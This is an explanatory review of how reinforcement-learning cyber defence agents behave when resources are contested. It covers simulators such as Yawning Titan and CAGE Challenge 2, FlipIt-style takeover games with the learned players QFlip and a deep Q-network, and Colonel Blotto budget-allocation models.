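# How learned cyber defence agents behave when resources are contested

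## Learned cyber defence agents and the resources they compete for

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents that watch a computer network and decide for themselves how to respond to an attack. Such an agent might inspect a server for signs of intrusion, remove an intruder from it, or set up a fake service that wastes the intruder's time. By convention, the defender is called the blue agent and the attacker the red agent, names that come from military exercises. Interest in autonomous defence comes mostly from a shortage of security staff. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that security teams can no longer handle the volume of attacks by hand. It also acknowledges that nobody was yet using learned defenders in practice.

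An attacker and a defender on the same network compete for many of the same things, such as control of the servers. Both also have limited time and effort, and if the attacker forces the defender to use more in one place, the defender has less for the rest of the network. How a learned defender behaves under that pressure depends on how it was trained, the simulator it was trained in, and the kind of resource being contested.

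### How an agent learns to defend a network

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring what happens. The *state* here is the condition of the whole network and everyone on it at a given moment. An *action* is a move the agent can make. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical reward scheme, in which the agent receives −2 when a host (a machine on the network) is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving things alone.

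Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives a hundred steps later weighs about 37% as much as the same penalty now. Most simulators also cut time into *episodes* of fixed length and reset the network after each one.

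The standard theory assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A real defender never sees the full state, so researchers model the task as a *partially observable* decision process, in which the agent receives only a filtered observation. If an agent can use a tool only ten times, its observation should include the number of uses left, because a policy cannot respond to a quantity it cannot see or infer.

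In the usual set-up, the "environment" is everything except the defender, including the attacker. The learning algorithm therefore treats the attacker's actions much like any other changes in the environment, rather than as the choices of an opponent.

### Yawning Titan and CAGE Challenge 2

A learning agent makes far too many mistakes to be trained on a live network, so researchers use what *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) calls autonomous cyber operations gyms. Some are emulated and run on real virtual machines. In the two that matter most here, the network is simulated and exists only as objects in a program.

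Yawning Titan is the more abstract. It comes from Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, describe its design. The network is a graph whose nodes are machines and whose edges are connections. Each node has a vulnerability score $v$ between 0 and 1, and markers for whether the attacker holds it, whether the defender knows that, and whether the node is cut off from the rest. Depending on the configuration, the defender can scan for intrusions, lower a node's vulnerability, restore a node to its initial state, isolate or reconnect it, or place a deceptive node. An attacker of skill $RS$ who attacks a node gets the score

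$$AS = \frac{100 \times RS^2}{RS + (1 - v)}.$$

The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the attack succeeds if its score, $AS$, is at least as high, so $AS$ is the percentage chance of success. An attacker with skill 0.25 has a 25% chance against a fully vulnerable node and needs four tries on average. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) uses a configuration in which one defensive action lowers a node's vulnerability by 0.2. That would reduce this attacker's chance from 25% to about 14%.

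Andrew and colleagues studied a ten-node network. The attacker entered through a random node, and a high-value target was placed as far from that node as possible. At each step, the scripted attacker first attacked a random node within reach, and the defender then restored or isolated one node. A run ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the attacker compromised the target. The designers penalised both defensive actions because otherwise the best defence would be to isolate every node.

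CAGE Challenge 2 looks more like an office. It is the second in a series of public competitions, and Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, set out its rules. The network belongs to a factory and has thirteen hosts in three subnets:

- The user subnet has five machines of little importance. The attacker starts with full ("root") access to one of them, and the defender can never evict it from there.
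- The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own host.
- The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running.

Firewalls separate the subnets, so the attacker has to work inwards. It discovers each host, discovers the services running there, exploits one, and escalates to root access. Once it reaches the operational server, it can disrupt the factory with an action named Impact.

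The defender takes one action per step. Sleep does nothing and Monitor sweeps the whole network. Eleven other actions need a target: Analyse inspects one host, Remove evicts an attacker who does not yet have root access, Restore wipes the host and works even against root access, and eight types of decoy imitate services that an attacker might try to exploit. Eleven actions on thirteen hosts, plus the two without a target, make 145. Escalation never fails once an exploit has succeeded, so the defender has little time to use Remove, the less disruptive option, before only Restore works. Decoys waste the attacker's time. The defender needs one step to place a decoy, and the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake.

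The decoys an agent can use also depend on the host. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that two of the simulator's three enterprise servers accept only one type of decoy, while the operational server accepts four. They also found bugs that probably shaped what earlier agents learned, including a decoy that could not be removed once it was in place. Their rewrite of the simulator, MiniCAGE, fixes these bugs and runs up to about a thousand times faster.

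The competition's attackers follow scripts. B-line is given part of the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without any of this information and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third, also named Sleep, never attacks, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

### Playing well against an opponent

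Unlike a scripted attacker, a real one reacts to being beaten, and game theory has terms for describing this. For example, suppose a defender can guard either a server or a laptop, and an attacker can attack either. The table gives the damage for each combination of choices.

| | Attack the server | Attack the laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard the server | 0 | 1 |
| Guard the laptop | 3 | 0 |

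The attacker tries to raise the number and the defender tries to lower it. This is a *zero-sum game*, since whatever one player gains the other loses.

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent policy. If the attacker always targets the laptop, the defender's best response is to guard the laptop, and the damage is zero. But if the defender always guards the laptop, the attacker's best response is to target the server, which causes damage of 3. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. No pair of fixed choices meets this condition here, so both sides must randomise. If the defender guards the server with probability $p$, attacking the server causes average damage of $3(1-p)$ and attacking the laptop causes $p$. These are equal at $p = 3/4$, where the attacker can expect damage of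 3/4 whichever target it chooses. By the same reasoning, the attacker should target the server only a quarter of the time, although the server is worth three times as much as the laptop.

*Exploitability* is how much an opponent gains by switching to a best response against a fixed policy. The attacker's equilibrium policy yields 3/4. If the defender always guards the server, the attacker's best response yields 1, so the defender's exploitability is 1 − 3/4, or 1/4. If the defender always guards the laptop, the best response yields 3, so the exploitability is 3 − 3/4, or 2¼.

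A game with two options per player is easy to solve by hand. In a simulated network, however, a policy maps every possible observation to an action, and there are too many policies to list. The *double oracle* method starts with a short list for each player and adds policies as it goes. Suppose the defender's list contains only "guard the server" and the attacker's only "attack the server". The attacker's best response to guarding the server is to attack the laptop, so the method adds that policy to the attacker's list. In the enlarged game the attacker always chooses the laptop, so the method adds the defender's best response, guarding the laptop. Solving the game again gives the 3/4 and 1/4 mixtures. No new policy improves on these, so the method stops. On a real simulator, each best response comes from a reinforcement learning run, so it is only approximately best.

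Training against one scripted attacker corresponds to a single step of this procedure. A defender trained only against the laptop thief would get a perfect score in training, then lose 3 to an attacker that knew its policy. The CAGE results show a milder version of this problem in trained agents. In 100-step episodes, where the highest possible score is 0, one entry scored about −54 against B-line and −29 against Meander. Another scored about −17 against B-line and −58 against Meander. Even among the leaders, different agents did best against the two attackers. The worse of an agent's two scores gives only a lower bound on the damage that an adaptive attacker with the same goal could do. It doesn't measure exploitability, because neither script is a best response to the agent's policy.

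A trained agent may not have found the best response even to its own training opponent. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) calculated the optimum for a simple Yawning Titan network, a line of 50 nodes with a fixed attacker who moves first. All 25 training runs reached the optimum when the reward was +1 for each step without a compromised node, but none of the 25 did with the more elaborate kind of reward that most simulators use, even though the attacker and network were the same. An agent may therefore depart from the best response simply because its reward made the task hard to learn.

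Cyber simulators are also not necessarily zero-sum. A penalty for each Restore lowers the defender's reward without raising the attacker's, unless the designer sets the attacker's reward to the exact negative of the defender's. This question does not arise in Yawning Titan, which supports only learning defenders, against attackers that act on fixed probabilities (Dstl, *YAWNING TITAN*, 2022). MiniCAGE can train both sides.

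### Four kinds of resource

"Resource" covers several things in this literature, and they follow different rules.

*Control of a machine* stays with one side until the other takes it, and neither side can save it up. CAGE 2 is mostly a contest for control of machines.

A *budget* is a fixed stock that shrinks as the agent uses it. If $b_t$ is the amount left at step $t$ and $c(a_t)$ is the amount that action $a_t$ uses, then $b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t)$, and the agent cannot choose an action that uses more than it has left. For example, a defender limited to twenty Restores for the whole episode would have a budget.

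Some capabilities accumulate. A store of working exploits grows through discovery and shrinks when use or exposure reveals them: $k_{t+1} = k_t + g_t - l_t$, where $g_t$ is gains and $l_t$ is losses. Dstl's *yawning_titan.agents.nsa_red* documents a simple example in Yawning Titan, a scripted attacker that can work on "zero-days", attacks that exploit flaws unknown to the defender. A counter advances day by day, and each time it reaches a threshold the attacker gains one more zero-day to use. The starting stock and the gain both default to zero, so users presumably have to change the settings for the stock to grow.

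A *shared capacity* is a limit on what several defenders can do in total at each step, such as the number of alerts a team of analysts can examine in an hour. If defender $j$ uses $u_j$ of a capacity $C$, then $\sum_j u_j \le C$ at each step. Defenders can use capacity that others leave unused in the same step, but it does not carry over to later steps.

### Pricing and rationing

A designer who wants an agent to use an action sparingly can either subtract from the reward each time the agent uses it or limit the number of uses. Both methods can produce the same average behaviour, but they give the agent different problems to solve.

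Suppose a defender has two steps left, today and tomorrow. An intrusion today will do 3 units of damage unless the defender restores the machine, and there is an even chance of an intrusion tomorrow that would do 10. If each Restore carries a penalty of 1, the defender should restore today, for a net saving of 2, and restore again tomorrow if there is an intrusion. Today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's. If Restore instead has no penalty but can be used only once, using it today saves 3 and keeping it saves 5 on average, so the defender should accept today's damage and wait. When uses are limited, each use gives up a possible later one, whose value depends on how many uses remain, how much time is left and what the attacker is likely to do, and a fixed penalty doesn't account for any of these.

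Most simulators deduct reward for some defensive actions. CAGE 2 deducts 1 per Restore, alongside its penalties for compromised machines and disruption. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator built for game-theoretic analysis, deducts 1 for restoring the network from its last checkpoint and 0.5 for blocking or unblocking a connection. In Yawning Titan, the penalties depend on the configuration. Andrew and colleagues set them for restoring and isolating, while King and colleagues set none. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.blue_agent* also contains an optional limit on deceptive nodes, with a default of one. A defender that has reached the limit can still move the first deceptive node it placed, so it has little reason to save them for later.

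Penalising an action does not reliably make agents use it less. Bates and colleagues trained some defenders in MiniCAGE on the standard reward, which penalises Restore, and others on a reward that had no action penalties and gave +1 for each step in which the attacker got no further than the user subnet. The second group used Restore less. One likely reason is that they had less to repair, since the attacker gained root access in the enterprise subnet 1.31 times per episode on average, against 21.80 times under the standard reward. A low count of penalised actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is conserving resources. The defenders trained without penalties did worse on some other measures. The operational server suffered 0.28 disruptions per episode, against 0.03 under the standard reward, and in the worst 5% of episodes they had more compromised machines (3.11 against 2.02).

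It is even less informative about hoarding, meaning holding back more than a best response to the opponent would. In the two-step example, a defender is hoarding if it keeps its only Restore when tomorrow's intrusion has a 10% chance, because it gives up a saving of 3 for an expected saving of 1. This is possible only because the unused Restore is still available tomorrow. An agent without a stock that carries over from step to step cannot hoard, though it can be passive or badly trained.

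CAGE 2 in its standard form gives the defender no stock of resources to save for later. Some things do persist, such as control of a host or a decoy already in place, but these are results of past actions, not a reserve the defender can use to act. The closest thing to a limited supply is the one action per step, and an unused action can't be carried over. Restores are unlimited. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the competition's baselines included an agent whose only action was Restore. It did much worse than a trained agent, but no rule limited how often it could restore. So when Kiely and colleagues found that nearly all entrants faced the Sleep attacker without using a single Restore, this was evidence that the agents could recognise a healthy network, not that they were saving Restores. To look for hoarding in CAGE 2, a researcher would first have to change the rules, for instance by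 capping the number of Restores per episode and showing the agent how many remain.

### What practitioners think the simulators lack

The people who build and use these simulators also have many complaints about them. Hicks and colleagues base their paper on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. The participants objected to attackers with fixed strategies because, much as the laptop example suggests, policies that learn against one script tend to fail when the opponent changes. The paper recommends using attackers that switch strategies or adapt and, where feasible, training attackers and defenders together.

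Another complaint is that simulators include "magic" observations, which no real monitoring tool could supply. Oesch and colleagues had already described a case in CAGE 2, where by default the defender sees every attacker action. They built a version with detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session, and the defender's performance changed markedly.

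Most simulators also treat time unrealistically. The two sides take turns and every action lasts one step, though in the competition's later edition, *cage challenge 4*, actions vary in duration. Strict turn-taking makes the defender look more effective. In the Yawning Titan experiments of Bates and colleagues, defenders with the simple +1 reward allowed 0.90 compromised nodes on average when the attacker always moved first, and 6.91 when the order was random, which sometimes gave the attacker two moves in a row. Hicks and colleagues also warn that short episodes of fixed length reward quick wins, whereas some real intruders wait for months before they act. Episode length would matter even more for an agent with a budget, because anything unspent at the last step is worthless to it.

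The paper recommends keeping rewards simple and close to the actual goal. It relies on experiments by Bates and colleagues, but some authors worked on both, so this is not independent confirmation.

The list of gaps does not include finite budgets or stocks that carry over. The nearest thing is a recommendation that users should be able to easily add or remove constraints on an agent's actions. A cap on Restores would be one such constraint.

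## Fighting for control of one machine: the FlipIt game

A defender can take back a server but cannot save up control of it for later, and has to decide how often taking it back is worthwhile. Restoring the machine every hour would leave an intruder little time on it, but would mean constant work and downtime. Restoring it once a year would take almost no work, but an intruder could go unnoticed for months. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modelled this problem as a game with two players, one resource and one kind of move. They had in mind advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded attackers who enter a system quietly and stay there.

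In FlipIt, each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button gives that player control of the resource and lowers its score by a fixed amount. The light flashes if the other player had control until then; otherwise, the press only lowers the score. Players can press at any time, but neither sees the other's presses, so a player can find out who holds the resource only by pressing its own button. A player's score, called its *benefit*, is the fraction of time it holds the resource, minus the amount deducted for presses per unit of time.

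The resource might be a password that the defender resets, or a computer whose software it reinstalls. Restore in CAGE Challenge 2 is a similar move, but FlipIt has no free monitoring or multi-stage attacks, and every move succeeds immediately. Each move lowers the player's score, but the number of moves is unlimited, so neither player has a limited supply to use up or save. The game is not zero-sum, because both players score worse if they both move too often.

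### The equilibrium when both sides move at regular intervals

The simplest way to play is to move at fixed intervals, starting at a random moment so that the opponent cannot predict the moves. Suppose the defender moves $a$ times per unit of time and the attacker $b$ times, with $b$ no larger than $a$. The defender's moves divide time into intervals of length $1/a$. The attacker moves at most once in each interval, and does so with probability $b/a$. Its move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it holds the resource for half of an interval in which it moves. The attacker therefore has control for $b/(2a)$ of the time, and the defender for $1 - b/(2a)$. If a move costs the defender $k_D$ and the attacker $k_A$, their benefits are

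$$U_D = 1 - \frac{b}{2a} - k_D a, \qquad U_A = \frac{b}{2a} - k_A b = b\left(\frac{1}{2a} - k_A\right).$$

Each attacker move gains $1/(2a)$ on average and costs $k_A$. If the defender's rate $a$ is below $1/(2k_A)$, attacking is profitable, and the attacker should speed up at least until it matches the defender. If $a$ is higher than that, attacking makes a loss and the attacker should stop. If $a$ is exactly $1/(2k_A)$, the attacker does equally well at any rate up to the defender's. Attacking faster than the defender wouldn't help in this case, since some moves would come while the attacker already had control.

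For the defender, moving faster reduces the attacker's share, but by less and less. Its best rate is the one at which the gain from moving slightly faster, $b/(2a^2)$, equals the cost $k_D$. Putting the two conditions together gives the equilibrium for a defender with cheaper moves than the attacker:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{2k_A}, \qquad b^* = \frac{k_D}{2k_A^2}.$$

For example, suppose control is worth 1 per unit of time, and a move costs the defender 0.1 and the attacker 0.2. The defender then moves 2.5 times per unit of time and the attacker 1.25 times. The defender holds the resource 75% of the time and spends 0.25, so its benefit is 0.5. The attacker holds it 25% of the time and also spends 0.25, so its benefit is zero. The table shows what happens as the attacker's move cost falls while the defender's stays at 0.1.

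| Attacker's cost per move | Defender's rate | Attacker's rate | Defender's share of control | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 75% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 67% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |

When the attacker's cost per move falls from 0.2 to 0.15, both sides move more often. The defender spends a third more on moves than before but controls the resource less of the time. The attacker gets more control, but the cost of its extra moves cancels the gain. Once the attacker's moves cost less than the defender's, the roles reverse and the defender slows down. A defender that restores a machine less often may therefore face either a weaker attacker or a much stronger one.

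When the defender's move cost is lower than the attacker's, the defender's equilibrium rate depends only on the attacker's cost, because the defender has to leave the attacker indifferent. If the defender's cost in the first row halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the defender still moves 2.5 times per unit of time, but the attacker slows from 1.25 to 0.625 and the defender's benefit rises to 0.75.

The defender can do better if it announces its rate first and has to stick to it. If that rate is slightly above 2.5, an attacker whose moves cost 0.2 each will drop out. The defender then holds the resource all the time and nets almost 0.75, compared with 0.5 at the equilibrium, while moving only slightly faster. This isn't an equilibrium when both sides choose freely, because a defender with no attacker would slow down, and the attacker would come back. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate that driving the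 attacker out is the defender's best choice whenever an attack costs at least about 54% as much as a defensive move.

They also prove that moving at regular intervals beats any random schedule with the same average rate, if each side draws its intervals independently from a fixed distribution and learns nothing about the other's timing during play. A random schedule wastes some moves by making them soon after the player's previous one, when it probably still has control, and leaves long gaps that give the opponent more time in control.

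### When one player learns the other's timing

A regular schedule stops working if the opponent can discover it. For example, an attacker with a stolen password can find out when the defender last changed it by trying to log in. Van Dijk and colleagues model this with a *last-move* player, who learns the time of the opponent's latest move each time it moves. Once a last-move attacker learns the time of one defensive move, it knows a regular defender's whole schedule and can strike immediately after every later move.

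In the example above, a defender that kept moving 2.5 times per unit of time would then control the machine almost none of the time and net −0.25. To make this attacker drop out, the defender would have to move more than 5 times per unit of time, twice the rate that stops an attacker without the information. Even then it would net only about 0.5.

The defender can instead wait a random time between moves, drawn from an exponential distribution. This schedule is *memoryless*, meaning the chance of a move in the next minute is the same however long ago the last one was. Knowing when the defender last moved therefore doesn't help the attacker, whose best response is to attack at regular intervals or not at all. If both sides' moves cost the same, a defender using the best exponential schedule gets a net payoff of about 0.13, while one moving at regular intervals can at best break even.

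A purely random schedule still wastes moves, so van Dijk and colleagues also tried one in which the defender waits a fixed time after each move, then a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. In their simulations, this raised the defender's benefit by between 15% and 140%, depending on the costs. When an attack cost twice as much as a defensive move, as in the first row of the table, the benefit rose from 0.5 to 0.72. They did not prove that this schedule is the best.

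Greedy is a rule for a last-move player who knows the opponent's distribution. It chooses the waiting time that maximises the average benefit up to the player's next move. Greedy finds the best response to an exponential opponent, but it can choose badly when a move with a poor short-term result would bring more benefit later. Against an opponent that moves at regular intervals, it sometimes stops playing after its first move. Both learning agents below use Greedy as a baseline.

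### QFlip

In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a last-move player with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. At each discrete time step, the agent either moves or waits. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each combination of observation and action. After each step, it adjusts one entry towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the best next action, multiplied by a discount factor that can be zero.

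QFlip comes in three versions. One observes the time since the opponent's last known move, another observes the time since its own last move, and a composite version observes both. The opponents don't react to QFlip's moves, and they draw the intervals between their own moves from a fixed distribution, which is periodic, exponential, uniform or normal.

When QFlip takes control of the machine, it cannot tell how long it will keep control, so it cannot calculate the benefit of the move. Oakley and Oprea therefore gave it no reward for waiting, a penalty equal to the move cost for moving while already in control, and a fixed positive reward for a takeover, which is larger against opponents who move less often. These rewards are a proxy for QFlip's actual benefit in the game, which the researchers measure separately.

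Against an opponent that moves every 50 steps, with a move cost of 25, the best possible benefit is 0.48. The agent achieves this by retaking the resource one step after each loss, so that it holds the resource for 49 of every 50 steps at an average move cost of 0.5 per step. With the discount factor at zero, so that only immediate rewards count, all 50 runs in each setting finished between 0.465 and 0.478. Oakley and Oprea also prove that, with this discount factor, QFlip converges to the optimum against any opponent that moves at regular intervals longer than QFlip's move cost.

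With the discount factor raised to 0.8 and random exploration switched off, 19 of the 50 runs ended more than 0.02 below the optimum after 500,000 steps. The worst scored 0.417. This may be because the agent can still collect the takeover reward a step later, so waiting at the right moment to move also gains value in the table, and the agent may settle into moving late. With exploration set to 0.1, the number of poor runs fell to three, and at 0.5 there were none. As in the Yawning Titan experiments of Bates and colleagues, some agents missed the best response because of how they were trained, even though the opponent was fixed and simple.

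An exponential opponent is harder to learn against when each move deducts more points from the agent's score. If the opponent moves every 100 steps on average, the agent's best reply is to move every 53 steps when a move deducts 10 points, and every 389 steps when it deducts 90. The agent has to try these long waits many times to learn their value. QFlip got close to the optimum within 16,000 steps when the deduction was small. When it was large, Oakley and Oprea ran QFlip for up to about 4.1 million steps.

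Against the opponent with the 50-step interval, QFlip did 5% to 50% better than Greedy on average for move costs below 45, mainly because Greedy sometimes dropped out by mistake. It also did about 15% better than Greedy against a uniform opponent, although its score there cannot be compared with a known optimum.

Greedy receives the opponent's exact distribution, but QFlip also had some information about its opponents in the experiments, although Oakley and Oprea describe it as needing no prior knowledge. They calculated the opponent's average interval in advance and used it to set the reward, though the algorithm can also estimate the interval during play. In separate tests against periodic and exponential opponents, they also matched the observation to the type of opponent. The composite version doesn't need this matching, but it has many more table entries to fill and learns much more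 slowly. Against the uniform and normal opponents, it needed 10 million steps to come within 0.01 of the best-performing version.

### Greige and Chin's deep Q-network

A table becomes unwieldy as the number of possible observations grows. Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, replaced it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of moving and of waiting. Their agent plays the defender and observes the time since its own last move and since the opponent's last known move. It receives 1 for each step in control and loses 4 for each move, so its reward matches its score in the game.

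The opponents again follow fixed rules. Some move at regular intervals of 10 to 100 steps, some do so from a random starting point, and others draw their intervals from an exponential distribution. In this version the defender wins ties, so the best reply to a regular attacker is to move on the same steps. Against an attacker with an interval of 50, the defender then keeps constant control and loses 4 points every 50 steps, for a net benefit of 0.92 per step. Greige and Chin report that the agent's score converged to the maximum. They show this in charts and don't state how far below the maximum it remained, so it is hard to say whether the network came closer to its optimum than QFlip did. They also report that the agent did better than Greedy against regular and exponential opponents.

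When the attacker moved every three or four steps, however, the agent stopped moving altogether and scored zero. Under the rules of the game, dropping out is a best response. To keep control against an attacker with an interval of three, the defender would lose 4 points by moving for every 3 it gained, and with an interval of four it would only break even. The analysis by van Dijk and colleagues predicts the same behaviour. Greige and Chin had expected the agent to match the attacker's pace, and they list preventing it from dropping out as future work. If giving up the server is unacceptable in practice, the reward function undervalues control of it.

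Greige and Chin also tested games with two or three opponents, which competed individually rather than as a team. The network outscored each of them and drove their scores below zero. Its average reward fell as opponents became more numerous or moved more often, partly because small timing errors greatly reduce reward in this game. Moving at the same step as an attacker is optimal, but moving one step earlier wastes the move and lets the attacker take over immediately.

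### Does beating a fixed opponent show equilibrium play?

Both studies show that an agent can learn a good reply to an opponent that doesn't react. The two strategies need not form an equilibrium, because an attacker that moves every 50 steps and loses the resource one step later has a strong incentive to change its schedule.

The policy that is optimal when QFlip trains against an exponential opponent would be highly exploitable by a last-move opponent, because it moves on a regular schedule. With an average opponent interval of 100 and a move cost of 10, the best reply to an exponential opponent is to move every 53 steps, which gives a benefit of about 0.59 by the formula of van Dijk and colleagues. If a last-move opponent moved immediately after each of QFlip's moves, QFlip would control the machine for almost no time, and the move cost would bring its benefit down to about −0.19. QFlip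 keeps learning during play, but each new experience changes an entry in its table by less than the one before, so it would probably adapt slowly.

Training against an equilibrium opponent would not solve the problem either. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the equilibrium defender moves 2.5 times per unit of time, and the attacker nets zero at any rate from 0 to 2.5. All of these rates are best responses, so a learning attacker could settle on any of them, including never attacking. But the defender only has a reason to keep its own rate at 2.5 if the attacker's rate is 1.25. An attacker can therefore get a perfect training score without learning the equilibrium rate.

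A more direct test would be to estimate the agent's exploitability by training a new opponent against a frozen copy of it. Neither Oakley and Oprea nor Greige and Chin did this. Their results are good evidence that agents can learn when to retake a machine, but little evidence of how the agents would cope with an attacker who was also learning.

### Contests over several servers

Most networks have more than one machine worth attacking. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended FlipIt to several resources and considered two kinds of attacker, one that needs to control all of them and one that needs only one. If an attacker holds each of two servers 25% of the time, at independent moments, it holds both at once about 6% of the time and at least one about 44% of the time. A defender with the same record on each server could therefore be fairly safe against the first kind of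 attacker but in serious trouble against the second.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, trained an attacker and a defender to compete for control of several servers. Moving target defence means changing a system repeatedly so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The attacker probes servers, and each probe that fails to take control makes later probes of that server more likely to succeed. The defender can reinstall a server, which removes the attacker and erases this progress but takes the server offline for a while. Both sides see only part of what is happening. The defence is adaptive because the defender uses what it sees to decide which server to reinstall and when.

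This changes the timing problem from FlipIt. Reinstalling a server can be worthwhile before the attacker controls it, because reinstalling erases the attacker's progress from earlier probes. But frequent reinstalls keep the server unavailable to its owner, and preventing such downtime is part of the defender's goal.

The three researchers used the double oracle method, with deep Q-learning to find each new best response. This comes closer to testing equilibrium play than measuring an agent's score against a fixed schedule does. But the process can stop too early if the learning algorithm misses an improvement. The QFlip runs that fell short show that a learning algorithm can miss improvements even in a much simpler game.

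Players in these contests can act as often as they like, but each action lowers their score. In takeover games with a fixed budget and many nodes, players also have to choose which nodes to neglect.

### When the price of a takeover changes

In basic FlipIt, a move always costs the same. Van Dijk and colleagues already suggested letting the cost depend on who has control, or on how long the opponent has had it. A recently infected laptop may need only a quick clean-up, but the defender might have to rebuild a machine if an intruder has had weeks to hide in it.

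*FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) makes the cost of a takeover attempt depend on the current physical state of the contested system, such as a vehicle or an industrial process. That state keeps changing while one side or the other is in control. At each step, both players choose a probability of attempting a takeover, so they have to consider the system's future state as well as who controls it now. If the attacker is pushing a machine towards a dangerous temperature, a defender who waits avoids the cost of a takeover now but may face a worse situation and a higher takeover cost later.

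Banik and Bopardikar calculate equilibria for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, meaning that the next state is proportional to the current one and costs grow with the square of the state. When a single number describes the state, the equilibrium probability of a takeover attempt does not depend on that number, because a larger deviation raises the stakes and the cost of a takeover in the same proportion. For more complicated states, they use approximations. The results are theoretical, with numerical examples, and no agents learned to play the game.

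### Adding an insider

The defender may also lose value while it controls the machine. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider, someone with legitimate access who can steal or leak part of the resource without taking it over. A malicious insider steals for personal gain, a corrupt one is paid by the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks by accident. The defender knows how likely each type is, but not which one it faces.

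If the insider takes a fraction $\gamma$ of what the defender controls, and the attacker's move costs $\sigma$ times as much as the defender's, the defender's equilibrium benefit falls from $1 - 1/\sigma$ to $1 - \gamma - 1/\sigma$. This holds as long as $\sigma$ is large enough for the defender to remain the faster player. With the earlier costs of 0.1 for the defender and 0.2 for the attacker, an insider who takes a quarter cuts the defender's benefit from 0.5 to 0.25. Part of the loss occurs because the attacker speeds up from 1.25 to 1.67 moves per unit of time while the defender's rate stays at 2.5, which reduces the defender's share of control from 75% to 67%.

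Jiao and colleagues also find that a defender can benefit when its own moves cost more. A malicious insider steals only if the defender has control often enough to make theft worth the effort. Suppose this requires the defender to have control more than 65% of the time. When the defender's move cost is 0.1, it has control 67% of the time, so the insider steals. If that cost rises to 0.145, the equilibrium attacker moves more often and the defender's share of control drops to about 64%. The insider stops stealing, and the defender's benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.275. This result depends on everyone knowing the costs and settling into the new equilibrium, so it is weak grounds for making a real defence more expensive.

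The paper also includes simulations of strategies calculated from its formulas rather than learned. In four experiments on a cloud-based system, a strategy designed for uncertainty about the insider gave the defender a total benefit of 8.3 to 8.7 over 36 runs, compared with 5.3 to 5.8 for strategies designed for particular types of insider. But Jiao and colleagues changed the attacker's strategy along with the defender's. With the costs they used, their formulas give the defender the same rate of 0.5 moves per unit of time in both cases, and only the attacker's rate differs. The defender therefore does better because the attacker moves less often, and could not obtain this improvement by changing its own strategy alone.

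## Dividing a limited budget across a network

In FlipIt, a player can act as often as it likes if it accepts the penalty for each move. A security team, however, has a fixed amount of effort for the whole network. A team with eight analysts can't add a ninth in the middle of an attack, and effort spent on one server is not available for the others.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

The standard model of this problem is *Colonel Blotto*, a game that *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces to 1921. Two players each divide a budget among several contests without seeing the other's allocation. Whoever puts more into a contest wins its whole value, and unspent budget is worth nothing.

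Suppose a defender has 60 units of effort, an attacker has 100, and they compete for four equally valuable servers. If the defender always puts 15 units on each server, an attacker that knows this can put 16 on each and win all four. Other fixed splits do no better, because the attacker needs only slightly more than 60 units to exceed the defender's effort on every server. Even an attacker with 50 units could win three of the four servers against the even split. The defender therefore has to randomise its split so that the attacker can't predict it.

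Equilibria of Colonel Blotto are hard to calculate, because a player that puts more on one server must put less on another. *General Lotto* relaxes this rule. Players must keep to their budgets only on average, so a player can overspend in one round if it underspends in others. If the weaker player has budget $X$ and the stronger has $Y$, the weaker player's equilibrium share of the total value is

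$$\frac{X}{2Y}.$$

In the example, the defender wins 60/(2 × 100), or 30%, of the total value. The attacker can hold the defender to this share by drawing its effort on each server at random between 0 and 50, which averages 25 per server and 100 in total. Each unit that the defender puts on a server then raises its chance of winning that server by at most 2 percentage points. A server is worth a quarter of the total, so each unit gains at most 0.5% of the total value and 60 units gain at most 30%, however the defender divides them. The defender can guarantee this share by leaving each server undefended 40% of the time, without the attacker knowing when, and otherwise drawing its effort at random between 0 and 50.

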